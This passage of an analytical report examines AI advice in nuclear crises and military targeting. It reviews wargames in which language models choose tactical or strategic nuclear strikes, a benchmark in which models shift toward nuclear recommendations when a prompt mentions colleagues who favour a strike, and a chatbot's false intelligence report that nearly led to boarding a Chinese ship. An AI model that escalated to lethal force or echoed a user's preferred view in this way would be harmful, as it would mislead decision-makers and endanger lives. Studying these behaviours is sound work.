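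The review gives much less support for removing people from decisions about nuclear strikes. Researchers can tell that an AI is better at spotting fake reviews because they know which reviews are fake, but they have no such answers against which to check forecasts of nuclear attack. The average scores also give minor and disastrous errors the same weight. A person who wrongly rejected 20 sound reports in 1,000 and stopped one mistaken launch would lower the system's accuracy by almost two percentage points, but would be well worth having if the sound reports concerned harmless tests.

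## Simulated crises with AI models and human players

Whether a person should override a recommended strike depends partly on how good the recommendation is. Nobody can check a machine's advice against past nuclear wars, so researchers put AI models into fictional crises and record which actions the models select. Nearly all of this work uses large language models, the type of program behind chatbots.

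The earliest studies are now mostly of historical interest because they tested older models. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran a wargame with five models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also took Burga's survey about North Korea. The studies below used later models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since.

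### Twenty-one games between three models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the King's College London experiment that received the most press coverage. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

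In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use (strikes on military targets). In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike (one aimed at cities) or went further.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher, out of 14 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher, out of 14 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
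| Reached all-out nuclear war, out of 14 | 0 | 1 | 2, both through simulated accidents |
| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The figure of 95 per cent describes whole games, not single decisions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that no model chose tactical nuclear use or anything higher in more than 11 per cent of its moves. An average game had about 31 moves across both sides. If each move had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching that level, 96 per cent of games would reach it at least once. Moves in a real game are not independent, but a modest rate per move can still make nuclear use nearly certain over a long crisis. The rate per move is more relevant to a president who asks for advice once, while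 the rate per game is more relevant to a staff that consults a model every few hours for two weeks.

Payne put all the actions on a numerical scale and counted everything from a single tactical strike upwards as nuclear use. This range also includes two threats to destroy cities, so a game could count as nuclear use even if nobody had fired a weapon.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more willing to escalate. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne suspects that its training to be helpful and harmless gave it a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute ban, and that the prospect of certain defeat could push it past that threshold. If so, a model that gave cautious advice in a test without time pressure might give very different advice when a president had seven minutes left to decide.

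Payne acknowledges that the games differed in more than their deadlines. In the open-ended games, the models competed over alliances and status. In some of the deadline games, Payne told them that the enemy meant to overthrow their government or might launch a nuclear attack within hours. For the first-strike crisis, Payne wrote in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in this crisis, the only time any model did so in the tournament, but the prompt had more or less recommended it.

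The forecasts may be a better guide to how useful a model would be as an adviser, because they can be checked against what the opponent did. Claude's forecast was within 50 points of the opponent's move, on a scale that went up to 1,000, about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. The 50-point margin was generous, since a formal diplomatic protest and a border incursion are only 47 points apart.

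Some of the worst forecasting errors came when a warning would have mattered most. Near the deadline of one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's threats usually went further than its actions, and predicted a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. Someone considering a pre-emptive strike needs this kind of forecast, and here Gemini failed to predict an attack, whereas most of the worry about AI advisers concerns false alarms.

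### Rules, goals and training texts

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction required both sides to choose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. Payne found it striking that no model chose any of the eight available concessions, but under these rules conceding usually meant losing territory.

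The LessWrong post focuses on another rule. Once a side had begun nuclear signalling, each of its moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an "accident", which always raised the move by one to three steps. There were 46 accidents, and they produced two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and tactical strikes in the other.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found much less escalation in their own game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI players on both sides. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goal matters more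 than the model. However, League and Dawson ran each of the three versions only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. The analysts say they cannot tell which difference was responsible, and propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the models' tendency to escalate to their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are largely about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. The doubts that officials express in private rarely get into the training data. League and Dawson saw a related problem in Napoleonic wargames, where the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history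 this way would be a poor adviser in a nuclear crisis unlike any before it.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) suggests that neither explanation is enough alone. In its experiment, nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on its last move in a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. The prompt asked them to win, ruled out retaliation and did not mention casualties, so launching was always the winning move. In one version, the country was already far ahead and would have won without launching. In that version, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 of their English runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none. The rules and the goal were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models.

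In the same version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when prompted in English and never when prompted in Japanese. Touchent then kept the English prompt but told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral consequences of a launch, which the prompt had left out. This fits Panda and Reddie's explanation, because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, though Touchent could not inspect the training data. Oddly, just telling Sonnet to reason in English more than doubled its launch rate from 40 per cent.

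The strike threshold, F / (F + W), helps to explain what went wrong in these games. F is the loss from a mistaken or needless strike, which Touchent deliberately left out of the prompt. If F is zero, so is the threshold, and any advantage from launching is enough to justify a strike. Claude Opus still took this loss into account, at least when its side wasn't losing. When defeat was otherwise certain, it launched in 90 per cent of the English runs.

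The results matter even though the games were artificial, because a defence ministry would also give its software a goal, and often a deadline. If the goal were to preserve the country's missiles, and the software had no instructions for counting the deaths from a mistaken launch, the ministry would unintentionally have built something similar to Touchent's game.

### The same question, five times

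*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) had no points or winners. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the data company Scale AI, prepared 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They changed the country and added sentences to turn these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

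In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and nearly all of these recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

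GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game, reached tactical nuclear use or higher in nine of its 14 games in Payne's experiment, and recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 50 of its escalation answers in the experiment by Jensen and colleagues. A government assessing whether GPT-5.2 was a cautious adviser could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which test it used.

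Nuclear threats are not harmless either. In Payne's games, the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions, threats included.

Opinions mentioned in a prompt can also influence a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some prompts, one calling the situation a threat to national survival and the other saying that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. The additions increased how often DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats or use by about 8 percentage points, and how often GPT and GLM did by about 4. The other five models did not change significantly. An official who mentions in the prompt that colleagues want to strike may therefore receive advice that repeats the colleagues' view but appears independent.

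The most troubling result is how often a model disagreed with itself.

| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five answers agreed | Escalation prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5-300B | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
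| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

Some of this disagreement is mild, as when a model recommends threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. At least four of the five answers agreed on 67 per cent of the prompts. But on about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others.

Someone who asks a model only once cannot see how much its answers vary. Suppose that a model would recommend a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An official who asks once could get that recommendation or a different one, and either would come with a fluent explanation. Two officials in different offices could ask the same question, get opposite advice and each believe that the model's answer supported their view. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of the nuclear answers came from prompts that produced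 a non-nuclear answer in at least one of the other four runs.

Five runs may be too few to show that a model's answers vary. If a model gives a nuclear answer one time in five, about a third of five-run sets will contain no nuclear answer. The share of prompts on which models' answers vary is therefore probably higher than 24 per cent.

Asking the model again is still an easy check, and if the answer changes, the official has good reason to give the recommendation little weight. Agreement is much less informative, because repeated answers from one model are not independent. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. League and Dawson compare repeated runs to weighing a steak many times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

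Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows a model's answers to vary, and shuffled the options each time. Engineers could reduce the variation by using a stricter setting and a fixed order, so that the same prompt would nearly always get the same answer. But this might only hide the problem, since a slightly different prompt could still change the recommendation, as Touchent's added sentence did.

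People are inconsistent too, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Experts might well disagree about these scenarios as much as the models did. But when human advisers disagree in a meeting, the president can hear both sides and ask each why. A single answer from a model doesn't show that the model might have answered differently.

These simulations do not measure how often the models' advice was wrong, because the scenarios have no agreed right answers. An official who doubts a language model's recommendation therefore has no proven record of accuracy to weigh against that doubt, and can reject the recommendation while still taking the sensor data very seriously.

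The LessWrong post suggests using AI only as a check that could stop an escalation but never start one. The low rate of nuclear use in the benchmark makes this appealing, but a model that opposed nearly every strike would block justified strikes as well as mistaken ones. Nobody has yet tested whether models can distinguish between them.

### Human players

Simulations in which people make the decisions give more insight into how they would respond to a model's advice. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a security policy group. The participants, who included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated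 misinformation and cyberattacks. The third kept these and added an AI that warned of possible bias but made no recommendations.

Participants tended to trust the AI when it agreed with them and dismiss it when it did not. One remark was that the AI "gave us confidence"; another was that nobody knew what it was optimising for. Outcomes often depended more on who spoke confidently than on the data.

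If leaders behave like this, the same leader could show both automation bias and algorithm aversion on the same day, accepting a recommendation to strike because they already wanted to and rejecting a recommendation to wait for the same reason. The machine would then make leaders more confident without correcting their judgment, and whether they vetoed a recommendation would depend on what they already thought.

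The evidence for this is fairly weak. It comes largely from participants' reflections, and the organisers had asked them to look for bias. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in decisions in the third round might have come from having already seen the crisis twice.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution who worked on both of the 2024 model studies, ran a much larger game with 580 human players. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), which she wrote with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports the results. The players faced a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command and control, and whether its own system was vulnerable to hacking.

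In the game, players who feared losing control of their weapons mostly did not fire them early. Overconfidence in hacking tools was the greater danger, because it encouraged teams to wage aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. By analogy, a leader who doubts the warning software may be safer than one who believes it has found every enemy missile, although the game did not test AI advice.

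Worryingly, vulnerable teams did become more inclined to let junior commanders or automatic systems launch, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by cutting communications. Players could therefore want less human control even though they were reluctant to fire.

### Threats that nobody can call off

A state might also automate its weapons to make its threats more convincing. A threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe, because retaliation would probably destroy the attacker, so a sane leader would be expected to back down. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver then knows that nobody else can prevent the crash. Handing the launch decision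 to a computer might work in the same way.

Schwartz and Horowitz compared human-controlled and automated nuclear threats in experiments with British citizens and members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike on Britain or other European countries if NATO responds with missiles or aircraft. In one version, people decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system launches automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's order.

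| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO intervened | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Less support for intervening | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| A nuclear accident seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

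The MPs, who are closest to the real decision, were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they did not find it more credible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later essay (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), therefore simplifies the findings slightly when it says that automation made the threats more credible and people readier to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or perhaps they thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. They may also have expected worse consequences. The survey asked about the chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon, and an MP might give the same answer in both cases but fear that a computer, unlike Putin, would not stop after the first.

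These effects are modest, and each MP read both versions, which may have made the contrast more obvious. The scenario also removed a real government's main difficulty, which is convincing the enemy that the automatic system exists and is switched on. Still, a leader under pressure might consider a 9-point fall in the opponent's willingness to fight worthwhile.

Automating a threat gives an advantage only if the other side believes that nobody will stop the launch. If NATO knew that Putin could cancel it, the threat would be no more credible than one made without automation, because he would still have every reason not to carry it out. A state that automates its threats therefore has a reason to make override slow, difficult or impossible, and to let its enemies know. Two public surveys offer weak evidence of this. In 2023 the researchers told people that a computer, not Putin, would make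 the final decision. In 2024 they dropped that sentence because a real system might include an override. The effect on support for intervening was then no longer clear, but the difference between the surveys could be chance.

A government could seek the benefit without the danger by keeping a secret override, or by only pretending to have automated anything. But its officers would have to know how to use the override, and an enemy's spies might find out. The government might instead settle for a human on the loop and require several officials to agree within a few minutes before the system could be stopped. A person could then still prevent the launch in principle, but would lack the time and perhaps the authority.

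The danger would be greatest during a false alarm. In the survey scenario, one mistaken radar track of a NATO aircraft would be enough to start a nuclear war, and the features that made the threat convincing would prevent a Russian officer from stopping it. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems and note that leaders may be reluctant to give up personal control. Soviet leaders declined to make Perimeter fully automatic, but it was meant for retaliation after an attack. A leader trying to hold conquered territory might judge the risk differently.

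## AI advice in the wars in Gaza and Iran

In the wars in Gaza and Iran, officers have approved attacks on targets that software helped to choose. The two governments behind the attacks have published little about how people reviewed the software's advice, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and their anonymous sources.

### Lavender and the errors commanders accepted

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system that searches data on people in Gaza for likely members of Hamas and other armed groups. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that, according to six intelligence officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The army had checked a sample of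 Lavender's results by hand and knew that about one in ten was wrong. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, repeats the magazine's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp" and thinks that relying on AI in this way may have led to civilian deaths.

The Israeli army denied this account in a statement to the *Guardian* that month. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

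Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite Elizabeth Dwoskin's later reporting for the *Washington Post* and attribute the problem to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They don't discuss why the officers who spoke to +972 would have been wrong about how long the reviews took.

The two explanations are compatible. A system that estimates how likely someone is to be a militant needs a cut-off, and a person has to choose it. A lower cut-off produces a longer list with more mistakes. If commanders have decided to accept a list that is 10 per cent wrong, a reviewer who sees only the data Lavender used will let most of those mistakes through, even if the review takes 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds.

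An average error rate can also hide much worse odds for some of the people on a list. Suppose a list has 1,000 names. The evidence against 800 of them is strong, and 5 per cent of those names are mistakes. The evidence against the other 200 is weak, and 30 per cent of those are mistakes. The list therefore contains 40 mistakes among the 800 and 60 among the 200, which makes it 90 per cent accurate overall. An officer who knew only the overall figure would have no reason to spend more time on the 200 doubtful names, where most of the mistakes are.

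By the strike threshold, someone who attacks at 90 per cent confidence treats the loss from sparing a real militant as at least a ninth of the loss from killing the wrong person. At 70 per cent, the fraction is at least three-sevenths. Commanders made that judgement for every case at once when they chose the cut-off. On this account people did control Lavender, but they made the important decision before any officer looked at a name.

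### Maven and the time for each target

The American system in the war with Iran had a much broader role. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces the Maven Smart System to a 2017 Pentagon project that searched drone footage for militants' hideouts. The contractor Palantir has since expanded it to combine satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data in one picture. When a commander selects a target on the screen, Maven proposes a unit to attack it, a weapon and a route. After the attack, it can review reports of the damage and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

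In the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Washington Post* reporting carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Maven included Anthropic's language model, Claude, but accounts of Claude's role differ. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says Claude ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) mentions only scanning and summarising documents. If Claude did draft the legal justifications, the military's lawyers were partly reviewing arguments produced by the same software that recommended the targets.

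Kahn and colleagues cite research in which 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. That average would equal the review time per target only if one person had examined every target in turn during the attack. Planners had built up target lists over many years, and Albergotti reports that reviewers look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. However, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express article that draws on a Bloomberg investigation,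 reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, leaving the military only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets.

The table shows how much the answer depends on who did the reviewing. Every row except the first is based on three days of preparation. The staff sizes come from the comparison with 2003 because Central Command has not published its own figures.

| Who reviews 1,000 targets | Hours worked | Average time per target |
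| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, during the attack | 24 without a break | 86 seconds |
| One commander, who must approve every target | 12 a day | About 2 minutes |
| A staff of 20 | 10 a day each | 36 minutes of staff time |
| A staff of 2,000 | 10 a day each | 60 hours of staff time |

A former senior defence official told the *Post* that a three-star commander usually gives the final approval. A commander with two minutes per target can do little more than trust the staff, so the quality of the review depends on them. Maven allows far fewer staff to do the work. If an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander had to share the 36 minutes in the third row, each would have about seven minutes.

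Seven minutes could be plenty of time to review an isolated radar station as a target. Reviewers can spend less time on easy targets and more on hard ones, but only if they know which ones are hard. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who feared that approval could become "a mere formality" because people were relying on the machine's output.

The United States also chose when to attack, and could have started the war later or with fewer targets. The pace fell after the first day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

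### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, soon after the war began, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media have given higher totals. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault.

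The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. American records still listed the site as military, although the school had been walled off from the compound and given its own entrance between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a play area by 2017, and the school had a website.

An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but used a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Reviewers later looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

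The *New York Times* reported that the images the military used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall and the play area were already there. Newer images might have helped, but the old ones should have been enough for someone checking whether the building was still military.

Officials told Bloomberg that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and that confidence in it stayed high throughout. If the reviewers all relied on the same wrong entry, their agreement was not independent evidence that the target was correct.

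Two checks that might have brought in other information were weak or possibly absent. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Cooper (The Intercept, 2026), and Bloomberg reports that nobody from the team reviewed the site. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip this on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

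People may have overridden a sound software warning before the strike on the school in Minab. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources thought this had contributed directly to the strike.

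The officials may have had an understandable reason for not acting on the alerts. The alerts concerned the age of the intelligence, and on a list compiled over decades they may have appeared for a great many targets, in which case any one alert would have been weak evidence of a mistake. Checking would still have been worthwhile, even if it had found only one school, because it would have taken little time. Ten minutes of internet searching for each of 1,000 targets comes to about 167 hours, or roughly one day's work for a staff of 20.

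### What nobody knows about Maven's part

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the mistake on the people who compile target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made it, since a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible if someone had told the AI to make those checks. The *New York Times* also quoted officials who thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

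Both reports date from March. Bloomberg's investigation later reported that Pentagon investigators had concluded that over-reliance on AI contributed to the error, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. The March reports may have been right that an old database explained the incorrect record, but too quick to dismiss reliance on AI, which can help explain why nobody caught the error.

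Bloomberg found that some military personnel had expected Maven to detect inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. If both accounts are accurate, the personnel were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing, which would make the mistake partly an error of omission.

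It is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, moved it up the list or only displayed an entry that people had made years before. One former official told the *Post* he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Planners added hundreds more locations in the weeks before the war, and another source did not know whether the school was among them. Nobody has said publicly who approved the target.

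Without Maven, the database would have contained the same mistake. But the military might not have been able to attack 1,000 targets in a day. A shorter list might not have included the site, or reviewers might have had more time to check it. Maven could therefore have made the strike more likely without making any error.

According to Defense Department data cited by Military Times, Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy. That would be alarming if nobody checked the results. It has little bearing on Minab, where the military already had the building's location but was wrong about its use.

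Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the company's dispute with the Trump administration over such limits had reached the courts by March. Those rules would not have protected the school, because people approved the target. As far as anyone knows, humans made the final decision in this case, as Cooper had said they always would.

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that might disqualify it. How much this helps depends on which sources the software searches. Rereading the same database will turn up the same wrong entry, but a program that also searched analysts' notes in other systems, or public maps, as some targeting experts have proposed, would have had a good chance of finding this school. Officers would then have to act on the result, which they reportedly did not do with the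 earlier alerts. They might also come to assume that a target is safe to strike if the software finds no problem with it.

### The Chinese ship

The false report about a Chinese ship, also from the war with Iran, apparently arose because a chatbot misinterpreted the data it had, whereas at Minab the software worked with bad data. CNN reported the case on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

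Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that in spring 2026 an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

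| Stage | What people did | Did the check work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst accepted the answer | No |
| AI writes up the finding as a standard report | The analyst sent it out; no account mentions a reviewer | No, or there was none |
| The report reaches military officials | They treated it as ordinary intelligence | No |
| Forces prepare to intercept the ship | Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off | Not at first |
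| Officials look at the report again, shortly before the operation | They found the error and called off the operation | Yes |

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That seems right for the analyst but is less clear for the officials who received the report. They learned only at the end that AI had helped to produce it, so until then they were trusting what looked like a colleague's work. Teaching them to be sceptical of machines would therefore have done little good.

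The second use of AI may therefore have done as much harm as the first. A raw chatbot answer might have made a commander hesitate, but commanders are used to relying on standard reports. A label on the report might have prompted the closer look earlier.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who worked on the hacking wargame, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. Officials also told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for checking AI-generated information, even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy aims to give AI to about three million personnel. Government tools may not be much safer than public ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and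 China* quotes a former senior official who described them as mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick".

Nobody has said publicly who asked for the closer look that caught the mistake, or why. If a rule required someone to recheck the original intelligence before any boarding, the system had a real safeguard, though a late one, but if one officer happened to find the report odd, the same mistake could get through next time.

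The officials had advantages that a president facing a missile warning lacks. They could call off the operation even with aircraft in the air, and the intelligence about the manifest still existed, so anyone could compare it with the report. They also had little to lose by pausing, since a cargo ship moves slowly. For most of the episode, the only condition for meaningful human control they seem to have lacked was information about where the claim came from.

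The US military planned to board the ship, not strike it. Some coverage blurred this distinction, including Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, which says the military nearly attacked the ship. A boarding party would have found out what the cargo was and could have left if it was harmless, whereas a missile would have destroyed much of the evidence along with the ship. Under the strike threshold, it is therefore reasonable to board a ship on weaker evidence than sinking it would require.

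Armed Americans on a Chinese ship could still have started a fight. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement of how China would have reacted. The incident is better evidence of how far a false claim about nuclear weapons can get. A leader considering a pre-emptive strike would rely on the same kind of intelligence.

### Mistakes without a total

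Nearly everything known about the ship comes from CNN. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) repeat its account, so they do not independently corroborate it. CNN had four sources, two of whom described the preparations to board, but they may have learned about the incident from the same briefing. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, although the Western Journal attributes the basic story to the department. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

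The evidence about Minab is stronger because much of it doesn't depend on anonymous officials. Anyone with the satellite images can see the wall and the play area, and eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the *Post* thought it showed an American Tomahawk missile striking a building near the school. What happened inside the targeting process is much less certain. People who blame the database, the software, the commanders or the staff cuts may have reasons to protect one of the others. The Pentagon's report might settle some of this. By October it had been almost complete for months, but officials were planning to withhold it until after the November elections.

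These cases show that several human reviews don't reliably catch a bad target. They don't show how often AI advice is wrong, or whether people would do better without it. Nobody has published the number of correct recommendations or of bad ones that reviewers rejected. Even a low error rate could cause many deaths. Ten mistakes as bad as Minab among 13,000 targets would be fewer than one in a thousand, but they could kill more than 1,500 people.

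There is also no good comparison with older methods, which led to terrible mistakes too. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) describes an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Before the second strike, American forces followed the victims' car for about eight hours, far longer than anyone had to assess the school in Minab, and still misinterpreted what they saw.

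*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, attempts to compare civilian harm before and after the United States introduced AI into its targeting. It found that harm rose, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI makes strikes safer, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because harm can rise for other reasons, such as more strikes or looser rules.

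False reports that nobody notices are never recorded as errors. One source told CNN that the ship incident was not an isolated case. Officials examined the ship report closely only when they were about to send armed people aboard. A false finding that merely added to a general impression of what China or Iran was planning might never be re-examined, and analysts could keep citing it for years.

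## What governments have promised and how the promise could be kept

A government could keep its promises on human control of nuclear weapons even if a chatbot's false finding helped persuade its leader to use them. Several governments have promised only that a human will make the decision. Others have also promised human control over whatever informs that decision, but none of them has publicly explained what that includes.

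### Informing, deciding and executing

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration repeated this pledge in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, but promised a human "in the loop" instead of "human control".

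When Biden met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in November 2024, they affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Software could detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response without breaching that wording, as long as a person then decided.

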